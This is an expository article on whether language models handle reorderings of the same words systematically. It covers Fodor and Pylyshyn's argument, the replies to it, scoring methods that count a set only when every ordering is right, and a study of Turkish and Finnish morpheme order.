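# Systematicity in language models: does a model that gets one word order right also get the reorderings right?

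## What systematicity means and why reordering tests it

Systematicity means that the ability to handle one arrangement of some parts comes with the ability to handle the other arrangements of the same parts. The standard example is that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". This seems so obviously true of people that an exception is hard to imagine. Whether it is true of language models is an open question that researchers have to settle by experiment.

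A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. To produce text, a program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the network again. The training target contains no grammar rules or statements about who loves whom, so the network handles word order as it does because that helped prediction. "Understanding" a sentence therefore has to mean something an experimenter can check, such as answering "John" when asked who does the loving.

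A reordering test keeps the tokens fixed and changes only their arrangement. The two sentences about John and Mary contain the same three words, so a difference in vocabulary cannot explain why a model gets one right and the other wrong. A model that ignored word order would give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The test excludes arrangements such as "loves John Mary", which has no settled meaning in English. A permitted ordering is an arrangement for which the test defines a correct answer, and a set of reorderings is all the permitted orderings of one collection of tokens.

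### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The idea in this form goes back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They criticized connectionism, which models the mind as a large network of simple units with weighted connections between them. Today's language models descend from such networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older "classical" view that thinking consists of operations on symbols that have parts and a grammar, much as sentences do.

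Classical theorists had already argued that a finite mind must build sentences out of parts, because a speaker can in principle understand an unlimited number of them. Connectionists rejected the premise because nobody's actual performance is unlimited. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to reach the same conclusion from a premise that connectionists would accept, so they based their argument on very short sentences.

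They start from the claim that human abilities come in linked groups. They compare a real speaker with someone who has memorised an enormous phrase book. The memoriser can learn any entry without learning the rest, and so might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. Vocabulary does resemble a phrase book, since a person can know the word "cat" and not know "deciduous conifer", so systematicity belongs to the mastery of syntax rather than of words.

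A mind with such gaps would be "punctate", a collection of separate abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that punctate minds do not occur, and that this is no accident. They extended the claim to animals without language. A punctate animal would be "aRb sighted but bRa blind", where aRb means that a stands in some relation R to b. For example, a trainer could teach it to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that animals are not generally built this way, apart from special cases such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may take in as an undivided whole.

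Suppose that English allows any sentence of the form noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases while "loves" is a transitive verb. Then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are both sentences, and anyone who has mastered the pattern knows both. The words must also mean roughly the same thing in each position. This condition fails for idioms, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help much with "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to thoughts. If anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, the two mental representations must share their parts.

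Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks provide no such reason. One proposal of the time used a separate feature for each combination of a person and a role, so the thought that John loves the girl would consist of the features "John-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-patient". A human reader can see that "John-agent" and "John-patient" both involve John, but in the network they are unrelated units, no closer to each other than either is to a unit for "has-a-handle". A designer can include all the features needed for both this thought and the thought that the girl loves John, or leave one out, and the result is an equally good network. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a network might still be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

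The factual premise rests more on examples than on measurements. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves said it was uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa (2020) reports in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* that critics have gone further and called the systematicity of thought a myth. He answers that the argument needs only some systematicity, since a theory must still explain why thought is as systematic as it is. The shortage of measurements matters less for language models, because experimenters can present every ordering to the same model and count how many it gets right.

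### A complete list does not explain itself

A model can get every sentence right even if nothing about how it works ensures that it will. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a stands for John, b for Mary and R for "loves", these are "John loves John", "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "Mary loves Mary".

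A mind could store this language as a list of four unanalyzed sentences. For so small a language, the list is probably the most efficient method, and it lets the mind handle all four sentences without error. But if every speaker knows all four sentences and never only three, the list cannot explain why, since a mind could just as easily store a list of three. Analyzing the sentences into two names and a relation does explain it, because the four sentences are all the ways of filling two places with two names.

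Aizawa puts the same contrast in terms of loss. Suppose a mind stores the four thoughts as four unrelated symbols, such as the suits of a pack of cards. If the heart stands for the thought that John loves Mary and the club for the thought that Mary loves John, losing the heart does not affect the club. A mind that builds its thoughts from parts can lose the ability to think that John loves Mary only by losing the concept of John, Mary or loving, or the means of combining them. Any of these losses also removes the ability to think that Mary loves John, so the mind would not have one ability unless it had the other.

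Only two of the four sentences are reorderings of each other. "John loves John" uses one name twice, and as Aizawa points out, a person might be able to think it without having a concept of Mary. The dependence is strongest among sentences with exactly the same parts, so rearranging words is a cleaner test than substituting them. The three names in "John introduced Mary to Bob" can be arranged in six ways, and a systematic mind that can think one of the resulting sentences can think the other five.

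### Replies to the argument

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that connectionists owed an account of structure and set out to supply one. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", the letter a fills the roles of first and third element and b fills the role of second. Every filler and every role gets its own vector, a list of numbers that a network can hold as levels of activity. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, an operation called the tensor product and written f ⊗ r. It then adds up the bindings:

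aba = (a ⊗ first) + (b ⊗ second) + (a ⊗ third)

A small example shows why the multiplication matters. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary be (0, 1). If the network only added the two names, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would both come out as (1, 1). Now let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of loved one be (0, 1). John ⊗ lover is a two-by-two grid with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and Mary ⊗ loved one is a grid with its 1 in the bottom right corner. "John loves Mary" is the sum of these two grids, with 1s on one diagonal. "Mary loves John" is built from the same four vectors but has its 1s on the other diagonal. The network can recover who fills each role by multiplying the grid by that role's vector. Smolensky shows that this recovery is exact as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity.

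So a network can encode both orderings from shared ingredients without storing a symbol for "John" in a particular place. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that this was never in dispute. In a passage that Aizawa quotes, they wrote that a designer can wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but could equally wire one to represent aRb if and only if it represents some unrelated zSq. The choice comes from the designer, not from the theory of networks. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) put the challenge as a dilemma: a connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building a symbol system inside the network is no alternative to symbol systems.

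Aizawa agreed that networks fail this standard but argued that symbol systems can fail it too. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, restate the central example. A symbol machine has a vocabulary that includes "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but blocks the three reversed sentences, such as "Mary loves John". The machine is still punctate, even though it builds its sentences from meaningful parts as the classical theory requires.

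Even a simple grammar can produce a sentence but not its reordering. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, compare two grammars. One has a single pattern, "subject loves object", with John or Mary allowed in either place, so it yields all four sentences or none. The other allows each name as lover and as loved one and produces "John loves Mary", but cannot produce "Mary loves John". Two sentence patterns are enough for that result: "John loves" followed by either name, and either name followed by "loves Mary", which together give every combination except "Mary loves John".

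Aizawa's standard of explanation comes from the history of astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. An astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre can match this by assuming that the two planets' motion is tied to the Sun's, but nothing else in the theory requires that assumption. If the planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, the fact follows without an extra assumption. By that standard, "use a systematic grammar" and "use a systematic network" are both assumptions that theorists add to fit the data. The philosopher Robert Hadley agreed that the two theories are in the same position, but concluded that both explain systematicity once they have the right extra assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replies that an arbitrary assumption undermines an explanation even when the result follows from it. Phillips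 (2007), in a review of Aizawa's book *The Systematicity Arguments*, suspects that many modellers will fault the standard rather than their theories, and doubts that planetary motion is the right example for cognitive science to follow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas defend a more modest version of the original claim. They argue that symbol systems are systematic "by default" because a punctate one needs extra machinery. To block some orderings, its designer has to split the names into classes and write a longer rule about which class may go where, and the only reason to choose the longer rule is the gap it creates. This seems right, but it turns a claim about necessity into one about simplicity, and which solution is simpler depends on the size of the language. With two names, it is simpler to list the four sentences. With a thousand names, a list needs a million entries, while the rule needs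 only the thousand names and one pattern.

Training determines a language model's weights, without anyone writing in a grammar or choosing features by hand. The architecture allows the model to learn a general rule, many stored strings, or a mixture of the two that works for some names and verbs but not others. The philosophical argument cannot show which of these a given model has learned.

### Behaviour and representation

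Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion was about how a mind represents things, whereas most experiments on models look at outputs. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that researchers often conflate the two. A model has behavioural systematicity if, when it answers correctly for one permitted ordering, it also answers correctly for the others. Representational systematicity is systematicity in how the model internally represents the parts and their arrangement. Smolensky's grids have it because they use the same vector for John in both roles, while the list of four sentences lacks it even though its outputs are all correct.

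Testing a model's outputs most directly measures its behaviour. If the model consistently gets one ordering in a set wrong, it does not behave systematically on that set. Getting every ordering right is evidence that it does, and the evidence is stronger when the model cannot have seen the strings in training, which is one reason experimenters use invented words. Correct answers on one ordering alone do not show whether the model also gets the others right, so some researchers give credit for a set only when every ordering in it is right.

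Inferring a model's representations from its outputs is much less secure, whether the model succeeds or fails. A model may succeed in a way the experimenter did not foresee. Vegner and colleagues recall a task from animal psychology in which the subject sees two items that are either alike or different, then has to pick another pair with the same relation. Later work found that certain animals that seemed to grasp the relation "same" were responding to how much variety a display contained, not reasoning about relations. Good test design can rule out such alternatives, and Vegner and colleagues use levels that Hadley defined in 1994 to grade existing tests by how much systematicity each requires. Even when a task requires it, they treat success only as evidence of systematic representations and look for proof in the model's internal workings.

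Failure is also ambiguous. A young child who does not search for a hidden toy may not understand that the toy still exists, or may have lost interest. Similarly, a network may give unsystematic answers because it never represents who loves whom in a fully systematic way, or because an early stage does and a later stage loses the information before it reaches the output. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to study how the model internally encodes the words and their roles.

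These distinctions let us define "robust" and "accidental" success, terms that people use loosely about learned behaviour. A success is robust if it follows from a rule that covers all the permitted orderings, so that the model would have been right on any of them. It is accidental if it depends on the particular string, either because the model memorised that string or because some habit happens to give the right answer there. The full list for the four-sentence language gets a perfect score through accidental successes, because removing one entry would leave the other three answers unchanged.

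## Scoring all the orderings of the same words together

To test whether a model's correct answer comes from a general rule, an experimenter can present every permitted ordering of the same words and score the answers together. The experimenter has to decide which orderings are permitted and what the right answer to each one is. A high score doesn't by itself show that the model uses a general rule, because a model can get many whole sets right simply by being accurate on individual orderings, or because every ordering in some sets is easy.

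### Which orderings are permitted

There are n! ways to arrange n different tokens, where n! (n factorial) is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Three tokens have 6 orders, four have 24 and six have 720. Repeated tokens reduce the number, because swapping two copies of the same token leaves the order unchanged. "The dog chased the cat" has five tokens, which would have 120 orders if they were all different, but "the" occurs twice, so only 60 are distinct. Most of the 60 are not sentences, and a test of who chased whom would keep only the original and "the cat chased the dog".

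The philosopher Kent Johnson (2004) argues in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* that natural languages are not systematic in the sense philosophers usually intend. He starts from Robert Cummins's definition, which covers rearranging the parts of a sentence and, in a stronger version, replacing them with others of the same grammatical category. English often breaks the stronger rule. "Put" and "stow" are both transitive verbs, but replacing "stowed" with "put" in "John stowed his gear" makes the sentence ungrammatical. So does replacing "showed" with "described" in "Alice showed Martha the book". Rearrangement can also fail, as when exchanging the pronouns in "he loves her" gives the ungrammatical "her loves he".

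Johnson rejects the reply that the categories are too coarse and should be split until all the words in each behave alike, on the grounds that linguists have no use for such categories. "Mary boiled the meat" can become "the meat boiled" but not "Mary boiled". "Mary ate the meat" can become "Mary ate" but not "the meat ate". "Cook" allows both changes. The natural explanation is that "cook" belongs to two overlapping categories, one containing "boil" and the other "eat". Three separate categories would not explain why "cook" resembles each of the other verbs. And if two words count as the same kind only when they share every grammatical property, the claim that language is systematic becomes true by definition and therefore empty.

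Johnson illustrates the emptiness with an imaginary network that accepts "John shot Sue", "Sue shot John" and "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John". The network has not learned English, but someone could always invent word classes that make its language perfectly systematic.

The objection weakens the claim that a whole language is systematic more than it weakens a reordering test, which needs only a part of the language where the exchange works. Both sentences about John and Mary, for example, are clearly English. But the objection does mean that the experimenter has to choose the permitted orderings from the grammar of the language before seeing the model's answers, because classes fitted to those answers could be used to excuse any failure.

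*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) builds this restriction into its definitions. Duneau's models answer questions about short stories such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk." A model generalises compositionally if its success on the training stories carries over to every valid story the grammar can build from the same parts, and invalid strings do not count. Duneau also keeps to a fragment of English without idioms or other meanings that depend on context.

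Names suit such tests because, unlike pronouns, they keep the same form in every position. The sentence must also make sense after the swap. Johnson can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but not the large sphere inside the small box. The reversed sentence is grammatical, but a model may get it wrong because the scene is absurd, not because of the word order. It is safer to use participants that could each plausibly perform the action on the other.

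### What reordering does to the right answer

The right answer to "Who does the loving?" is "John" for "John loves Mary" and "Mary" for "Mary loves John". A model that ignores word order gives the same answer to both, so its average accuracy is 50% and it never gets a whole pair right.

For other questions, such as multiple-choice questions with the options reordered, the right answer stays the same. The model should ignore the order here, but a stable answer is not enough, because the model may pick the same wrong option every time. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of models' preferences for certain option positions, stresses this difference between consistency and correctness. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) measures the two separately over all 24 orders of four options. It reports the average accuracy, the share of orders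 on which the model makes its most common choice, and whether that choice is correct. The last measure is lenient, because a model that is right on 13 of the 24 orders gets full credit.

A test can also have the model judge whether an arrangement is valid. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2024) does this for Turkish and Finnish words, which speakers build by adding a string of endings to a root. The model is given the root, the endings and a candidate word, and has to say whether the word is grammatical. An ill-formed arrangement is then a permitted ordering too, because it has a correct answer, "no". Similarly, "loves John Mary" could appear in a test of grammar but not in a test of who loves whom.

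In some tests, reordering changes the right answer for some items but not for others. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, trained networks to name the logical relation between two sentences of an artificial language, and then presented the sentences in the opposite order. "All blickets wug" entails "all red blickets wug", so swapping them changes the right answer from entailment to reverse entailment. But if one sentence is the negation of the other, swapping them leaves the right answer unchanged. In a related test that replaced, added or removed single words, Goodwin and colleagues counted only the edits that changed the right answer, so that a network could not pass by ignoring the edit.

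### Average accuracy and the all-correct score

Suppose a test has N sets, each with k orderings of the same words. The average accuracy, A, is the share of all N × k answers that are right. The all-correct score, C, is the share of the N sets in which every answer is right.

Researchers scored other groups of related items in this all-or-nothing way before they applied it to reorderings. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to existing test items, usually so that the right answer changed. In one item, the model must judge whether a caption about two chow dogs fits a pair of photographs. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the caption false. A group of such variants is called a contrast set, and a model is consistent on it only if it gets every variant right. Gardner and colleagues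 warn that contrast sets can reveal failures but can't confirm that a model has succeeded, because nobody can write out all the inputs that resemble a given item. This limit applies less to reorderings, since a program can list every ordering of the same words, but a model that gets them all right may still fail on other words.

Ismayilzada and colleagues base "coherence", the strict score in their Turkish and Finnish study, on a measure from Storks and Chai's *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (2021). Storks and Chai tested whether models that classify texts rely on the right evidence. In one dialogue, a speaker mentions having a cast on one leg after going back to an aerobics class, and two turns later mentions ripping the ligaments in one ankle. The whole dialogue supports the statement that the injury happened at the class, but no shorter stretch of it does. A model gets strict credit only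 if it judges the whole dialogue and every shorter stretch correctly. A lenient version averages the accuracy on the stretches. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, judged 70.9% of whole dialogues correctly but scored 47.5% on the lenient measure and 39.0% on the strict one.

Average accuracy sets a minimum and a maximum for the all-correct score, C. Suppose a model is tested on 100 sets of six orderings and its average accuracy is 0.9, so 60 of its 600 answers are wrong. If each error falls in a different set, 40 sets are entirely correct and C is 0.4, the minimum. The maximum is 0.9, which occurs when the model gets all six orderings wrong in ten sets and makes no errors in the other 90.

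The same reasoning works for any numbers. There are N × k × (1 − A) errors, and each spoils at most one set, so the spoiled share of the sets is at most k(1 − A). In the other direction, the all-correct sets contain N × k × C right answers, which cannot exceed the N × k × A right answers in the whole test. Therefore:

max(0, 1 − k(1 − A)) ≤ C ≤ A

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) derives these limits as whole numbers of items, first for pairs and then for sets of any size.

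Between the limits lies the score to expect if success on one ordering told us nothing about success on another. If each answer is right with probability A, independently of the rest, all k answers are right with probability A × A × … × A, or A^k. This is the independence baseline. For an average accuracy of 0.9, the values are:

| Orderings per set (k) | Lowest possible C | Independence baseline | Highest possible C |
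|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

An all-correct score therefore means little without the accuracy and the set size. A score of 0.5 is slightly below the baseline for sets of six and far above it for sets of 24. With pairs, an accurate model's score can barely differ from the baseline, so a test needs many pairs to detect a difference.

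Johnson and Marasović turn the comparison with the baseline into a probability, which they call relative consistency. They count all the ways to distribute a model's right answers over the items and calculate the share in which the all-correct score is no higher than the model's own. In one of their examples with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy gets 45% of pairs fully right, and a model with 75% accuracy gets 55%. The baselines are 42% and 56%, so only the first model beats its baseline, although the second scores higher on both measures. The models' relative consistencies are 93% and 37%.

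The same calculation distinguishes two results from Gardner and colleagues. A grammatical parser and a reading-comprehension model had nearly equal all-correct scores, 17.3% and 17.6%, but their accuracies were about 55% and 40%, so their baselines were about 31% and 16%. The parser scored well below its baseline, which means that success on one member of a pair tended to go with failure on the other. A model produces this pattern if it often gives the same answer to both members when the right answers differ. For example, a model that ignores word order completely can't tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", so it has a baseline of 25% and an all-correct score of zero.

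### Why beating the baseline is not enough

A score above the baseline has a simpler explanation than systematicity: some sets are easier than others. Suppose that a model gets every ordering right in half of the sets, and in the other half gets each ordering right with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. The average accuracy is again 0.9. For sets of six, the all-correct score is

C = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8^6 ≈ 0.63

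That is well above the baseline of 0.53, although the answers within each set don't depend on each other. The easy half might consist of common words for which the model memorised each ordering separately.

Differences in difficulty between sets always push the score in this direction, because the average of several numbers' k-th powers is never smaller than the k-th power of their average. Such differences are normal. In an artificial-language test by Goodale and Mascarenhas, the model was perfect on 51 of 100 strings across all the variations they tried and scored zero on another 25. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026), in which a model repeatedly judges the same candidate answers in different orders, calls exact independence unlikely because every run shares the same model, prompt and candidates. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their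 calculation wrongly treats all items as equally difficult.

Difficulty can also vary within a set, and then A^k is too high an estimate of how often independent answers would all be right. If a model gets the usual ordering right 99% of the time and the unusual one 61% of the time, its average accuracy is 0.8 and A² is 0.64. If its answers were independent, the chance of getting both right would be 0.99 × 0.61, or about 0.60. Where the orderings fall into recognisable types, multiplying the separate accuracies is better than using the average.

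A conditional measure, how often the model gets the other orderings right when it gets one right, is closer to the definition of systematicity. If answers are independent and equally difficult, this measure equals A for sets of any size. In the example with easy and hard sets, it is (½ × 1² + ½ × 0.8²) ÷ 0.9, or 0.91, slightly above the average accuracy of 0.9. Calculated separately, it is 1.0 for the easy sets and 0.8 for the hard ones, the same as the accuracy in each half, so the apparent link between orderings disappears.

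To control for difficulty, the experimenter can group the sets by features such as word frequency and sentence length, or by how well the model handles the same words in other sentences, and make the comparison within each group. Grouping the sets by the answers under study would be circular. Another method is to build artificial sets by taking the answer to each ordering from a different set of similar difficulty. The artificial sets keep the difficulty but break any link between orderings of the same words. If the real sets have a higher all-correct score than the artificial ones, difficulty does not explain the whole surplus.

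Such controls remove part of what links two orderings, the model's knowledge of the words they share. An experimenter who uses them measures only whether the pattern carries over.

Goodwin and colleagues tested networks on pairs of sentences containing invented nouns and verbs. They took the pairs whose logical relation a network had classified correctly, swapped the two sentences and checked the new answer. This limited the test to invented words that the network had already handled correctly in one order. For most logical relations, the networks were right again at least 87% of the time. Where one sentence negated the other, the figure was only 57% to 67%, depending on the network, even though the swap didn't change the right answer. Training on roughly nine times as much data raised this to between 66% and 84%.

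The same networks scored 93% to 96% on new sentences made of familiar words, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. The matching baseline for the conditional measure would be accuracy on all the exchanged negation pairs with invented words, rather than these scores on familiar words. These small networks also predate today's large language models, so the numbers illustrate the method and do not describe current systems.

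For pairs, Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses it to compare the mistakes of vision models with those of people. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items by chance. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by its largest possible value, so it is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical.

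Kappa, which measures agreement between two observers beyond chance, can be applied to the two orderings of a pair. If a model is right on each ordering 90% of the time and on both 85% of the time, it is wrong on both 5% of the time, so the results agree on 90% of pairs. Chance would give 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa corrects for average accuracy, but differences in difficulty between sets can still raise it.

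### Guessing and fixed habits

The all-correct score is especially useful when a model can get a high average with a simple strategy. In the Turkish and Finnish test, most words come with one valid arrangement and four invalid ones. For these words, a model that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time but never gets a whole set right. A model that answers "yes" or "no" at random gets, on average, half the answers and one whole set in 32 right.

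Ismayilzada and colleagues compare models against a baseline that always answers "no". They report macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro-F1 scores the "yes" and "no" answers separately and averages the two scores. Each score combines precision, the share of the times the model gave that answer that it was right, with recall, the share of the cases where that answer was correct that the model identified. With one valid and four invalid arrangements, always answering "no" scores 0.89 for "no" and 0 for "yes", an average of 0.44.

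Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because a model that always picks option A gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. *MMBench* (2023), a test of models that answer questions about images, introduced a procedure called CircularEval to address this. Each question is asked once per option, with the first option moved to the end of the list each time, so the correct answer appears once in every position. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly every time. In one example, a model counting the apples in a picture gives the right number in three of the four rotations and so fails the question. A model that always picks the same letter never passes a four-option question, and one that guesses at random passes once in 256 attempts on average.

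The change of scoring affected models very differently. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-4v fell from 85.1% to 74.3%. If every question had four options and the single-pass scores matched the averages over all rotations, independent answers would give about 2% for OpenFlamingo and 52% for GPT-4v. OpenFlamingo's score is close to that estimate, while GPT-4v tended to answer a question correctly in every rotation or in none. Part of GPT-4v's excess over 52% must come from some questions being easier than others.

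A model's average can also stay almost the same while its all-correct score is much lower. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 41.9% on MMSI, a spatial-reasoning test, when asked each question once. It averaged 41.4% over rotations of the answer options but got every rotation right on only 26.1% of the questions. The paper also notes that questions with more options have more rotations and therefore count more in the average. The same problem arises when sets of reorderings differ in size, and averaging within each set first gives every set equal weight.

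The rule is stricter for questions with more options. If a model were 90% accurate and its answers were independent, it would get all four rotations of a question right 66% of the time, but all seven rotations only 48% of the time. *MangaUB* (2024), a test of how well models understand comics, has questions with up to seven options. For questions with more than four, it adds a score that gives credit if the model's most common answer is correct. This score helps show what a model knows despite its preference for certain positions, but it would defeat the purpose of a systematicity test because a model can get credit even when it fails on some orderings.

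Rotating the options also tests something different from exchanging John and Mary. CircularEval measures whether a model can ignore the order of the options, which should not affect the answer, while a question about who loves whom measures whether the model can use the order of the words. A model could do well on either test and badly on the other.

### Sampled orderings and repeated runs

Since n! grows so quickly, experimenters often test only a sample of the orderings, and a sample can miss failures. Suppose that a model fails on 2 of the 24 orders of four items, and the experimenter picks 4 of the 24 at random. The first order picked is one of the 22 good ones with probability 22/24, the next with probability 21/23, and so on:

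(22/24) × (21/23) × (20/22) × (19/21) ≈ 0.69

A model that fails on two of 24 orderings would still pass a test of four randomly chosen orderings 69% of the time, and a test of twelve 24% of the time. All-correct scores are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same number of orderings per set and choose them in the same way. CircularEval uses four of the 24 orderings of four answer options, chosen so that the correct answer appears in every position. A model could still pass if it fails only when one particular wrong option comes immediately before another.

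Chance also affects the score because a model may answer the same question differently when its words are sampled at random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measures this by asking identical questions repeatedly. It counts a model as consistent on a question if its results match those of a hypothetical oracle that answers correctly 99% of the time. A model that answered each of 24 orderings correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 24 right in only 79% of runs. Its all-correct score would then fall below 1 even though it could handle every ordering.

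Repetition also makes it harder to pass by luck. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that the chance of guessing the same five-option question right ten times in a row is about one in ten million.

Ismayilzada and colleagues avoided most of the random variation by always taking the most probable next token. This makes the results easier to repeat, but it hides how firm each answer is. A model that gives the correct yes-or-no answer a probability of 51% gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%. A fuller test runs each ordering several times and estimates its success rate separately. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* adds a control by repeating the original order, for comparison with the changed orders. If answers vary as much when the order stays the same as when it changes, the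 variation is no evidence that order matters. If one ordering fails on nearly every run while the others succeed, that is a real gap in the model's behaviour.

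## Turkish and Finnish words built from the same parts

Speakers also have to put the parts of a word in the right order. A morpheme is the smallest piece of a language that carries meaning. "Cats" contains two, "cat" and the plural ending "-s". Turkish and Finnish are agglutinative, which means that their speakers build long words by attaching one morpheme after another to a root. *TurBLiMP* (2025), a test of Turkish grammar for language models, notes that speakers easily produce and understand many rare but correct words. A model is unlikely to have memorised them all.

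Ismayilzada and colleagues illustrate their study with the Turkish word "kişiliklerin", which means "of the personalities". The root "kişi" means "person". The suffix "-lik" turns it into "kişilik" ("personality"), "-ler" makes the word plural, and "-in" adds the meaning "of". The three suffixes can follow the root in six orders: kişiliklerin, kişilikinler, kişilerlikin, kişilerinlik, kişiinlikler and kişiinlerlik. Only the first is correct Turkish, so a systematic model has to accept it and reject the others.

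### Building words and judging them

The study appeared in October 2024, and the authors presented it at the NAACL conference in April 2025. It has two tasks. In the productivity task, the model receives a root and a shuffled list of suffixes and has to build the word. Only an exact match with the expected word counts. In the systematicity task, the model answers a separate yes-or-no question about whether each finished word is grammatical.

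The Turkish words come from essays written for university courses. The researchers split the words into morphemes with a program and settled ambiguous cases by hand. They then selected 1,049 words with 477 different roots, about 150 words for each number of suffixes from one to seven.

The Finnish set has 480 words from web text, each with one to six morphemes added to the root. Some of these morphemes come before the root, so the test covers compound words as well as suffixes. For example, in "lainanvälityspalveluja" ("loan brokerage services"), the words for "loan" and "brokerage" come before the root "palvelu" ("service").

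Every word appears in two versions, one with its real root and one with a nonce root, invented so that it cannot have been in the model's training data. Turkish suffixes change their vowels and consonants to suit the end of the root, so the researchers kept each root's last vowel and last consonant and changed other letters. "Yürek" ("heart") became "yivek", and the prompt explained that "yivek" means "yürek". The suffixes and their correct order stayed the same.

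To make invalid words, the researchers generated the other orders of each valid word's suffixes and chose the four results closest to it in spelling. They measured this by Levenshtein distance, the fewest letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into the other. Words with two suffixes have only one other order, so their sets contain two words instead of five. Words with one suffix can't be reordered, so the researchers replaced the suffix with one that does not fit. For example, the model had to accept "sohbetler" ("conversations") and reject "sohbetyin". The researchers checked the invalid words by hand and corrected the label of any that turned out to be valid.

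The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two sizes each of the open models Qwen2.5 and Aya-23. Each prompt included one, three or five solved examples with the same number of morphemes as the test word. The main results use five examples and English instructions. For comparison, two native speakers of each language did the same tasks. For each type of root, they were given ten words of each length, which came to 70 words in Turkish and 60 in Finnish.

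### Average and all-correct scores

The study's average measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" answers. In the table, macro-F1 comes first in each cell and the all-correct score second, both out of 100. The researchers did not test Aya-23 on Finnish because the model does not officially support it.

| | Turkish, real roots | Turkish, nonce roots | Finnish, real roots | Finnish, nonce roots |
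|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 41.2 / 0 | 41.2 / 0 | 40.7 / 0 | 40.7 / 0 |
| Aya-23 8B | 67.5 / 36.0 | 51.5 / 18.4 | – | – |
| Aya-23 35B | 81.8 / 55.8 | 72.1 / 41.8 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6 / 45.1 | 66.0 / 33.1 | 68.3 / 39.2 | 59.4 / 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.9 / 66.8 | 75.3 / 48.3 | 69.0 / 42.5 | 62.2 / 33.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.4 / 70.7 | 62.1 / 33.3 | 77.7 / 52.3 | 56.8 / 25.0 |
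| GPT-4 | 91.6 / 76.6 | 78.8 / 51.4 | 85.2 / 66.2 | 74.8 / 50.6 |
| Native speakers | 98.8 / 95.7 | 99.1 / 97.9 | 89.4 / 75.0 | 91.7 / 75.8 |

GPT-4 had the best scores of the six models. Its all-correct score was 19.1 points below the native speakers' on real Turkish roots and 46.5 points below on nonce roots. In Finnish, the gaps were 8.8 and 25.2 points. Every model scored lower on nonce roots than on real ones, while the speakers scored about the same on both.

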